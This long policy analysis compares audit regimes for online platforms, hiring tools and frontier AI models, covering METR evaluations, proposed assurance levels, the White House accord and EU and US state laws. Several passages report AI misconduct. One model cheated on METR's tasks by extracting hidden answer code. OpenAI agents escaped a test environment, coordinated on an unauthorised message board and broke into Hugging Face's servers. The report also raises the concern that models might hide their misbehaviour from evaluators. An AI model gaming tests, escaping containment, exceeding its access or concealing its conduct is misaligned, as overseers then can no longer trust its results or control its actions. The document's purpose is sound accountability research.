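Readers learn little from the overall opinions. A platform gets the same failing grade whether it failed one minor duty or ten important ones, so nearly every platform fails. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful. In 2025, the duty platforms failed most often was to promptly tell people who reported content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors gave negative conclusions on this duty in 43% of reports.

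KPMG, which performs some of these audits, describes the fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% as a steady improvement. Some of the fall probably does reflect improvement, but the percentages leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor fails a platform on a duty one year and reaches no conclusion on that duty the next, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

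### Auditors who declined to conclude

Holznagel counts 14 provisions on which EY gave no conclusion for Facebook, and six on which KPMG gave none for TikTok. They included the main duties on systemic risks and the protection of children. The European Commission was investigating both platforms, and EY said the investigators might have significant evidence that it had not seen. The European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms, had advised its members to withhold a conclusion in many such cases.

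The 2024 rules let an auditor give no conclusion if it cannot reach reasonable assurance and explains why. Holznagel argues that this does not justify skipping a duty because a regulator is investigating it. EY reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully, so the company was not withholding evidence. Auditors never see everything a regulator might have, and an investigation is usually a reason to look harder. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms were worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

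FTI did reach conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating the company. It was the only auditor in the first round to give negative conclusions on the systemic risk duties. For example, it found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected those risks. X also claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data separately, but did not produce that assessment. FTI left some duties out of its report too, but X's *TIUC DSA Audit Report* (2024) gives a different reason: there was not enough evidence to support any level of assurance.

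X did not carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, arguing that the Commission might interpret the duties differently. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Companies can have good reasons for changing auditors, and some EU laws require it, but only two of the 19 companies did so after the first round. X moved from the strictest auditor to one it could expect to give no conclusion on the same duties.

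Auditors also disagreed about how investigations should affect the overall opinion. According to KPMG, X's 2025 audit report had no negative conclusions on individual duties but gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. This seems to conflict with the 2024 rules, which allow a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion, also because of the number of investigations.

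### Disagreements about the duties

The DSA requires platforms to let users, such as influencers promoting products, label their posts as advertising. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audit reports on eight platforms that influencers commonly use. All eight passed, although their auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and checked it with different degrees of care. Chapman (2025) argues more generally in *From Ambiguity to Accountability* that without clear standards, an audit's value depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines the terms.

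EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law. Holznagel thinks auditors cannot avoid giving them, because otherwise they check a company against its own reading of its duties. He gives the example of Facebook's feed without profiling. Campaigners had complained that Facebook did not save a user's choice of this feed, but EY did not mention the problem.

Holznagel also criticises how little the auditors reported about algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY states that it gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems. He calls this a white flag. EY did, among other work, check the recommendation system's code and documents against YouTube's published description. That can show whether the description is accurate, but not whether the system pushes harmful videos to teenagers. The 2024 rules require auditors to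 test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts or think a test is necessary.

Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied 19 audit reports and found significant problems even in how auditors did a more factual task, verifying the data that platforms publish about their own decisions.

The audit firms accept part of the criticism. Deloitte's *Internet regulation spotlight on the Year 1 DSA audit outcomes* acknowledges that platforms interpreted terms differently, so their benchmarks varied significantly. KPMG says the duties on systemic risk need further guidance. But if auditors invented their own meanings for "timely", two of them could reach opposite results from the same facts. Holznagel accepts that his approach would make audits more subjective, but thinks a range of interpretations would help people agree on what the law requires. That could work over many years, but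 it would be quicker for the Commission to publish criteria.

The Commission has begun to do this for one duty. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting children. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies now compare their own measures with these guidelines. In the third round of audits, which companies were still publishing in December 2026, FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking the age of all its users and gave it a negative conclusion on protecting children. The guidelines may not explain this result, because FTI had also failed Pornhub on this duty the year before and had been strict with X before the guidelines existed.

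### A fixed calculation and a borrowed method

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | How a hiring tool treats different groups | Whether a company meets its legal duties |
| Criteria | A formula with no pass mark | Broad legal terms and the company's own benchmarks |
| Result | Impact ratios | A graded conclusion on each duty and an overall opinion |
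| Checks on the auditor | No licence or regular inspection | No special licence; the company must check the auditor's independence and expertise |
| Penalty for the company | Up to $1,500 per violation, but none for a bad ratio | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

New York's approach makes results easier to check. Two auditors with the same data should get nearly the same ratios, and a reader can recalculate them from the published applicant numbers. But an auditor can follow every rule without telling an applicant whether the tool is fair. DSA auditors can say that a company has broken the law and what it should change, as FTI did with X. Their conclusions are harder to check because readers cannot see most of the evidence, and another firm might have interpreted the duty differently.

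Adding a pass mark to New York's formula would let auditors decide whether a tool passes, but it would not fix missing data or make employers admit that they use a covered tool. DSA audits would be easier to compare if their criteria were more precise, though a company could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so its search function will need yearly audits, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). (The EU has separate rules for the AI models themselves.) Under the 2024 rules, the first audit should cover a period starting about four months after the designation, with a report due by around the end of 2027. The rules already mention chat functions built on large language models, and under them the auditor should assess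 the company's controls before choosing tests. Unless the Commission publishes more specific criteria first, the auditor will have to start from OpenAI's own benchmarks.

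## What do outside evaluators of frontier models do today?

Accounting firms do most of the audits under the Digital Services Act, but other organisations examine the most capable AI models. These organisations include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and small research groups such as Apollo Research and METR. They mostly work by voluntary agreement with developers. Brundage and colleagues surveyed this work as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few got earlier or deeper access under confidential contracts, and developers sometimes used evaluators without naming them. Tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models.

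### Two METR assessments

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting on their own. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it had examined how four developers used AI agents inside their own companies. The two projects had quite different terms.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Four developers |
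|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the model capable enough to create a risk of catastrophic loss of control, for example by automating AI research? | Could agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI start running without human knowledge or permission? |
| Access | The final model and a "railfree" version, both through an API; the model's written reasoning; OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire | Each company's most capable internal models and their written reasoning; non-public information on how the company used and monitored AI |
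| Time | METR's summary gives no number of days | An assessment window of four weeks |
| Who paid | METR's donors | METR's donors |
| Control over publication | OpenAI had to review and approve the text | Companies could remove their own non-public information or leave the project, but could not veto the report |
| Conclusion | METR did not believe that the model would "enable fully automated AI R&D" | Agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments", but could not make them highly robust |

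METR had planned to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, when it excluded attempts that involved cheating.

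METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It based its conclusion largely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. An accountant whose main test had failed would need other evidence before giving an opinion, and could not get much of it from the client. METR disclosed the problem, so readers can give its conclusion less weight.

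METR was also reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving and shared the incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. But METR would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave less, since they might only have learned to hide it. It thinks tests before release cannot determine whether a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

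OpenAI had the right to approve the text of METR's evaluation. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

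None of the four developers in the project could block the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. However, any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did. METR promised to mention redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

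METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for this work. Developers give it access and free use of their models, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the project. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Accountants' independence rules deal mostly with money, so they would not cover most of this pressure.

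### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had coordinated the break-in over several days on an unauthorised message board. They stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

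A statement like this covers information that the investigators saw but could not publish, not information they never saw. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests.

The three investigators called their work an investigation, while OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it a "third-party assessment". Fortune magazine later called it an "independent audit".

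### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

Developers have their own way of classifying outside work. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading AI developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three functions that an outside assessor can serve:

- Confirmation: the assessor checks the developer's own evaluation. This can mean repeating tests, reviewing the method, or examining whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion.
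- Robustness: the assessor tests the same safety claim with different methods, which the assessor chooses.
- Supplementation: the assessor adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a test in a specialised field.

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored just below the danger limit on a test about biological weapons. To confirm the result, an assessor might rerun the same questions or check whether they measure the ability to make a weapon rather than general knowledge of microbiology. A robustness assessment might give the model a new set of laboratory problems. If the developer had no biologists, it might hire some to write the test. The Forum says this last kind of work is less about judging safety claims. In accounting terms, it is closer to consulting than to assurance.

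METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol mainly served the robustness function. OpenAI describes its independent testing in general this way, as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. METR has also done confirmation work, such as reviewing the methods OpenAI used to test gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. METR published its recommendations and what OpenAI did about them.

In confirmation, an outside evaluator can agree with a developer's conclusion but find the argument for it inadequate, which an accountant would find odd. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample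 size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". But METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

For this review, METR also used material from an earlier one. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that material included a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report.

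The Forum says its report "does not cover broader AI auditing practices", and it excludes assessments of whether companies comply with regulations. It acknowledges that no technical standards exist for evaluating frontier models' capabilities, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. It plans a later publication to match its three functions to the established vocabulary of testing and accreditation. According to the Forum, developers bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, is most likely to give useful results. That is sensible for a company seeking technical help, but it lets the company decide which of its claims an outsider examines.

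### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the developer as a whole, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes the system after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
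- Each component is safe by itself, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still cause harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
- The company protects its public product well but leaves the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, where a thief could copy them.

The Hugging Face incident fits the first of these. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that it did not intend to release, so an evaluation of its public products would not have covered that model.

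Under the proposal, auditors would examine the company's models and other software, its computing hardware, and its governance, including who can approve a release and whether staff feel able to object. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. For most of this, they would need non-public material such as incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, they might work at the company's offices or on computers it monitors.

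Auditors would also choose their own tests and criteria, not just check the ones the company prefers. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst, as the rules for financial auditors allow in some cases. In METR's project, by contrast, a company could have withdrawn without any trace in the report.

METR has come to a similar view about scope through experience. In a progress report, METR (2026) called regular assessments of a whole company "much more promising" for misalignment risks than tests of one model at its release. It has since listed a second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

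### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers can't judge how thorough an audit was from its scope alone, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, the auditor gets more access and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal documents | Most of the company's statements, including that it follows its written policies and has no undisclosed systems |
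| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of logs; interviews across the company | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models, training data and relevant decisions; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
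| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus surprise inspections and checks on the chips themselves | That nobody has invented an entirely new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

Suppose a developer says it has trained no model more powerful than the one it sells. At AAL-1, the auditor would get this claim in writing and mostly have to believe it. At AAL-2, the auditor could examine a sample of training logs and records of computer use, but a secret training run might be outside the sample.

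At AAL-3 the auditor would try to account for all the company's computing power. If its data centres could do 100 units of work in a month and the known projects used 98, a secret run could have used at most two. This works only if the usage records are genuine, and a determined company might tamper with them. At AAL-4 the auditor would check the records against the hardware, take apart some chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who reported hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues compare this to verifying an arms control treaty and suggest it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

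They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. One of their first examples is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. They also say that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", and concede that other industries might not count AAL-1 work as an audit.

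The proposed wording at AAL-1, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks", resembles the conclusion of an accountant's review. The AAL framework lists typical methods and access but, unlike the standards for reviews, does not yet set a minimum amount of work, so two AAL-1 audits could differ greatly in effort.

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 illustrates how much an evaluator may have to trust the developer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Lucas Sato of METR later explained that the published evaluation left out some of the checklist's details and exact language, but said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Even so, readers could not see exactly what OpenAI had promised, whereas users of an accountant's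 report can at least read the company's own accounts.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the frontier. In January 2026, they thought it could be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. METR's four-company project seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 because it covered more than a single product but relied heavily on information the companies selected.

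AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The proposal gives early 2027 and late 2027 respectively as possible dates, but only if large investments began soon, and it calls both dates uncertain. The main obstacles are technical problems, such as proving what a data centre full of chips has been doing, and persuading companies to open their records. Money is a smaller obstacle if the proposal's rough cost estimates are anywhere near right, since Enron paid $25 million for its audit in 2000.

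People from METR, Apollo Research and the insurer AIUC contributed to the proposal, and their organisations could gain work or influence if developers adopted it. Even so, it is more open than most sales material about what its lower levels would miss.

### The International Network's guidance

Governments have started to write guidance for evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. It completed its first best-practice document in 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

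*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the steps of an evaluation in order. The evaluator first decides why the test is necessary and defines the ability it should measure, then finds a benchmark that measures this ability and is neither too easy nor too hard. If every leading model scores 98%, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. The evaluator should also consider whether the questions were in a model's training data, which would raise its score.

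Evaluators comparing models should always mark the answers in the same way, but they need not always use the same prompts. One model may answer best when it gets a worked example first, while another does better without one. Identical prompts would show how each model responds to that prompt, but different prompts might give a fairer picture of what each can do. Evaluators should record every prompt change and its effect on the results. If another AI model does the marking, they should compare its marks with human judgements on a representative sample.

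This is useful advice, but it covers little of what METR did in the projects above. The Network leaves out tests of agents (though it says many of its practices also apply to them), deliberate attempts to defeat safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also gives no guidance on interpreting results, such as whether a score of 61% makes a model dangerous.

The Network plans further guidance, especially on agents, and some of its members have published separate advice. France's institute recommends first deciding who will use an evaluation, for what decision, and which results would change that decision. Accountants similarly require an assurance engagement to have intended users. Canada's institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would keep some test material secret, such as questions about biological weapons.

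### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators with deep access depend on people inside the company to explain what they are looking at. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI dismissed him around the start of October 2026, along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the company's investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on its safety team.

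OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement on 9 October, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

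The researchers gave a different account in a joint letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

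The three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

The accounts of Korbak's dismissal are partly compatible. OpenAI could have seen some of his messages to METR as a breach of its information rules, while he saw them as part of his job. Outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the messages and the rules. But an evaluator like METR needs a developer's employees to answer questions that nobody foresaw when the contract was written. If employees are unsure which answers could get them fired, they will probably say less, and the evaluator may not realise what it has missed.

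## What do laws and pledges now ask of an outside examiner?

Until late 2026, American developers of frontier models mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders like METR examine their work. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, and each promised to bring in an outside examiner. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) The promise is not legally binding. Laws in the European Union, California and New York also mention outside examiners, but they use different names for them and set different requirements.

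### The four layers of the accord

The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The text takes up a single page and is deliberately light-touch, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It asks each company for four layers of "controls and audits", which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

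- Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The main concerns are cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The company must also make sure that its models do not hack into computer systems.
- An internal team: its staff check that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator": this outsider assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
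- An independent committee of the board: its members oversee the other three layers, receive their reports and make sure that the company fixes problems.

The clause about hacking responds to recent incidents in which models got out of test environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed such incidents.

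The arrangement resembles the one for a listed company's accounts, which involves internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. However, the accord does not specify who hires the outside examiner. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee hires the outside auditor.

The outside examiner examines the company's controls, so the work is closer to a SOC 2 examination than to a test of a model. How much it reveals depends on what "as intended" means. Suppose a company's software flags any AI agent that contacts an outside server during a test, and staff are supposed to review each flag within a day. An examiner could pick 40 flags, find that staff reviewed 39 of them on time, and conclude that the control works. But the company also intends the software to detect break-ins. A more demanding examiner could stage 20 harmless break-ins and might find that the software flagged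 only 11. Both examinations would satisfy the accord, but the first would miss a serious weakness.

### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to run the SEC and so has experience of overseeing auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

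| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditor therefore has to be in place up to a month before the standards are. A company might ask its new auditor to help write them, which would be useful, but the auditor would later be judging its own work. The board committee may also hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing.

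The White House's description of the job also changed between September and December. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", but the December statement mentions only an auditor. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies agreed to form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Under the accord, the company does the monitoring and the outsider checks whether it does so properly. An outsider who did the monitoring could not also assess it independently. The wording may just be loose, since the same phrase covers both the internal team and the auditor. But a company could use it to justify hiring a contractor to monitor its models and calling that contractor an auditor.

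The Reuters report does not mention any appointments, and at that point the companies still had four weeks to make them.

### What the accord leaves undefined

The most detailed criticism of the third layer came from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a security assessment firm that sells this kind of work and also certifies AI agents under AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article for Fortune, objected that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

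One of Desai's examples is a firm that helped design a company's controls, then agrees to assess a narrow set of them and writes a favourable report. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, published methods and an independent check on the quality of their work. She also wants reports to state what the assessor left out.

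Schellman would probably gain from such rules. If they relied heavily on accreditation, they would favour established assurance firms over research groups like METR, which have more experience with frontier models. But Desai, an assurance professional herself, writes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, that assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Anyone can also check her main criticism, that the accord lacks these definitions, without having to trust her.

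The accord leaves out more than Desai lists. It sets no criteria for the examiner to apply, apart from what the company intended its controls to do. The examiner has no stated right to see any particular model, record or employee. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the broader criticism in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies are free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

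The examiner's report goes to the board committee. No public authority receives it or can punish a company for what it contains, an objection Görgen (2026) raises in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. The work can still count as assurance. Under the IAASB's framework, the intended users can belong to the same organisation as the responsible party, for example when a supervisory board wants an independent check on what the executives tell it. But the accord's stated aim is to give customers and the public confidence as well. They would have to base that confidence on knowing that an examination had happened, without seeing the result.

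The December statement did not address Desai's points. The minimum standards due in January apply to the companies' controls, so they may not cover the examiner's qualifications or independence.

Some supporters of the accord see it as a beginning, others as enough already. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", according to Basu. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a cautious welcome. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices, which could include rules defining the role of their own examiners.

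### Testing by the federal government

An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 instead has the government do the examining. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models for federal testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). It also tells agencies to develop benchmarks for models' cyber abilities. Companies do not have to take part, and the government cannot use the order to block a release. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order explicitly creates no licence, permit or approval requirement.

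### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks", such as help with making chemical or biological weapons. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must have both its own staff and "independent external evaluators" test a model, with two exceptions. It can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. It can also skip them if it looked for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

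To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect trade secrets. None of these qualifications concerns money. The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. It sends their reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or explains why it used no outside evaluators.

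The AI Act itself gives the Commission a stronger power. If the Commission cannot tell from a developer's documents whether the developer is obeying the law, or wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint "independent experts" to do so. These experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one they are examining. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses.

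### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes the extent to which "third-party evaluators" were involved.

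California's law does not define outside evaluators or require a developer to hire any, so a developer could report that it used none. But a developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework says outsiders will test every new frontier model, the developer must have them do so until it publishes a revised framework and explains the change. A developer could make its voluntary promise under the White House accord enforceable by describing its outside examiner in its California framework.

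California's approach resembles the American accountants' proposal of 1932, under which companies would disclose their own accounting methods and follow them. Unlike that proposal, California's approach doesn't include an auditor to check that companies do what they disclosed.

SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly third-party audits from 2026. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill.

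New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. Legislators dropped the yearly outside audit included in an early version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments, which brought the text close to California's in 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, requires developers to describe how they use third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

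### The texts compared

| Measure | Word for the examiner | Who qualifies | Independence test | Access | Who receives the findings | Penalty for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | "Auditor or evaluator" | Not defined | "Independent", with no definition | None specified | A committee of the company's board | None |
| June 2026 executive order | None; federal agencies do the testing | Does not apply | None | Whatever the company agrees to, up to 30 days before release | The government | None |
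| EU code of practice | "Independent external evaluators" | People with expertise in the risk, testing experience and good security | "Independent", but the listed qualifications do not cover financial ties | "Adequate" access, information and time | The AI Office | None under the code itself |
| EU AI Act | "Independent experts" | People with expertise in AI whom the Commission appoints | Independent of every AI provider | The Commission can demand it | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
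| SB 53 | "Third parties" and "third-party evaluators" | Not defined | None | None | The public, through the developer's own report | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | The same as California | Not defined | None | None | The public, through the developer's own report | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

What matters most in practice is whether a developer must use an outside examiner or only disclose whether it did. If a developer releases a powerful new model that no outsider has tested, it can comply with California's law by saying so, provided its framework did not promise a test. If it has signed the EU code, it must qualify for one of the code's two exceptions and explain this to the AI Office. It could still keep its promise under the White House accord, because the outsider only has to assess the company's controls.

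The EU code and the accord also differ in what the outsider examines. An evaluator under the code tests a particular model and might find that it can help someone make a weapon, while an examiner under the accord might never run such a test. But the accord covers controls during training as well as use, so its examiner could look at how a company contains internal prototypes like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. An evaluator who tests only models on their way to market might never hear of such a prototype.

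The penalties are also less closely tied to outside examination than they may appear in the table. California and New York can punish a developer for a false report or a broken promise, but not for failing to hire an evaluator it never promised to hire. A developer that ignores the EU code can try to show another way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The clearest penalty for obstructing an outsider is the EU's fine for refusing access, which applies only to examinations that the Commission has ordered.

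None of these measures guarantees that the public can read the examiner's own report. By contrast, the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish their audit reports, and New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish a summary of each bias audit. The public is therefore entitled to learn more about an outside examination of Facebook's complaints system than about one of a frontier model.

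## Which preconditions of auditing does AI evaluation lack?

In July 2026 Illinois went further than California and New York and became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028 a large developer must hire a third party each year to check whether it has complied with the state's AI safety law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. The SEC made a similar demand in 1941, seven years before American accountants approved a written list of such standards.

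An Illinois auditor could adopt the accountants' requirements for training, independence and enough evidence to support an opinion. All three make sense for AI, but they don't help an auditor decide how much evidence is enough to call a model safe.

### Eight preconditions

The table compares what made financial auditing dependable with what evaluators of frontier models have now.

| Precondition | When auditing acquired it | What AI evaluation has in late 2026 | Status | Gap |
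|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed criteria | 1934, when American auditors began judging accounts by "accepted principles" | Developers' own safety policies and voluntary frameworks, but no shared limit on how dangerous a model may be | Partial | Large |
| A subject that holds still | From the start, because a balance sheet describes one day | Models and safeguards that developers may change within weeks | Absent | Large, perhaps permanent |
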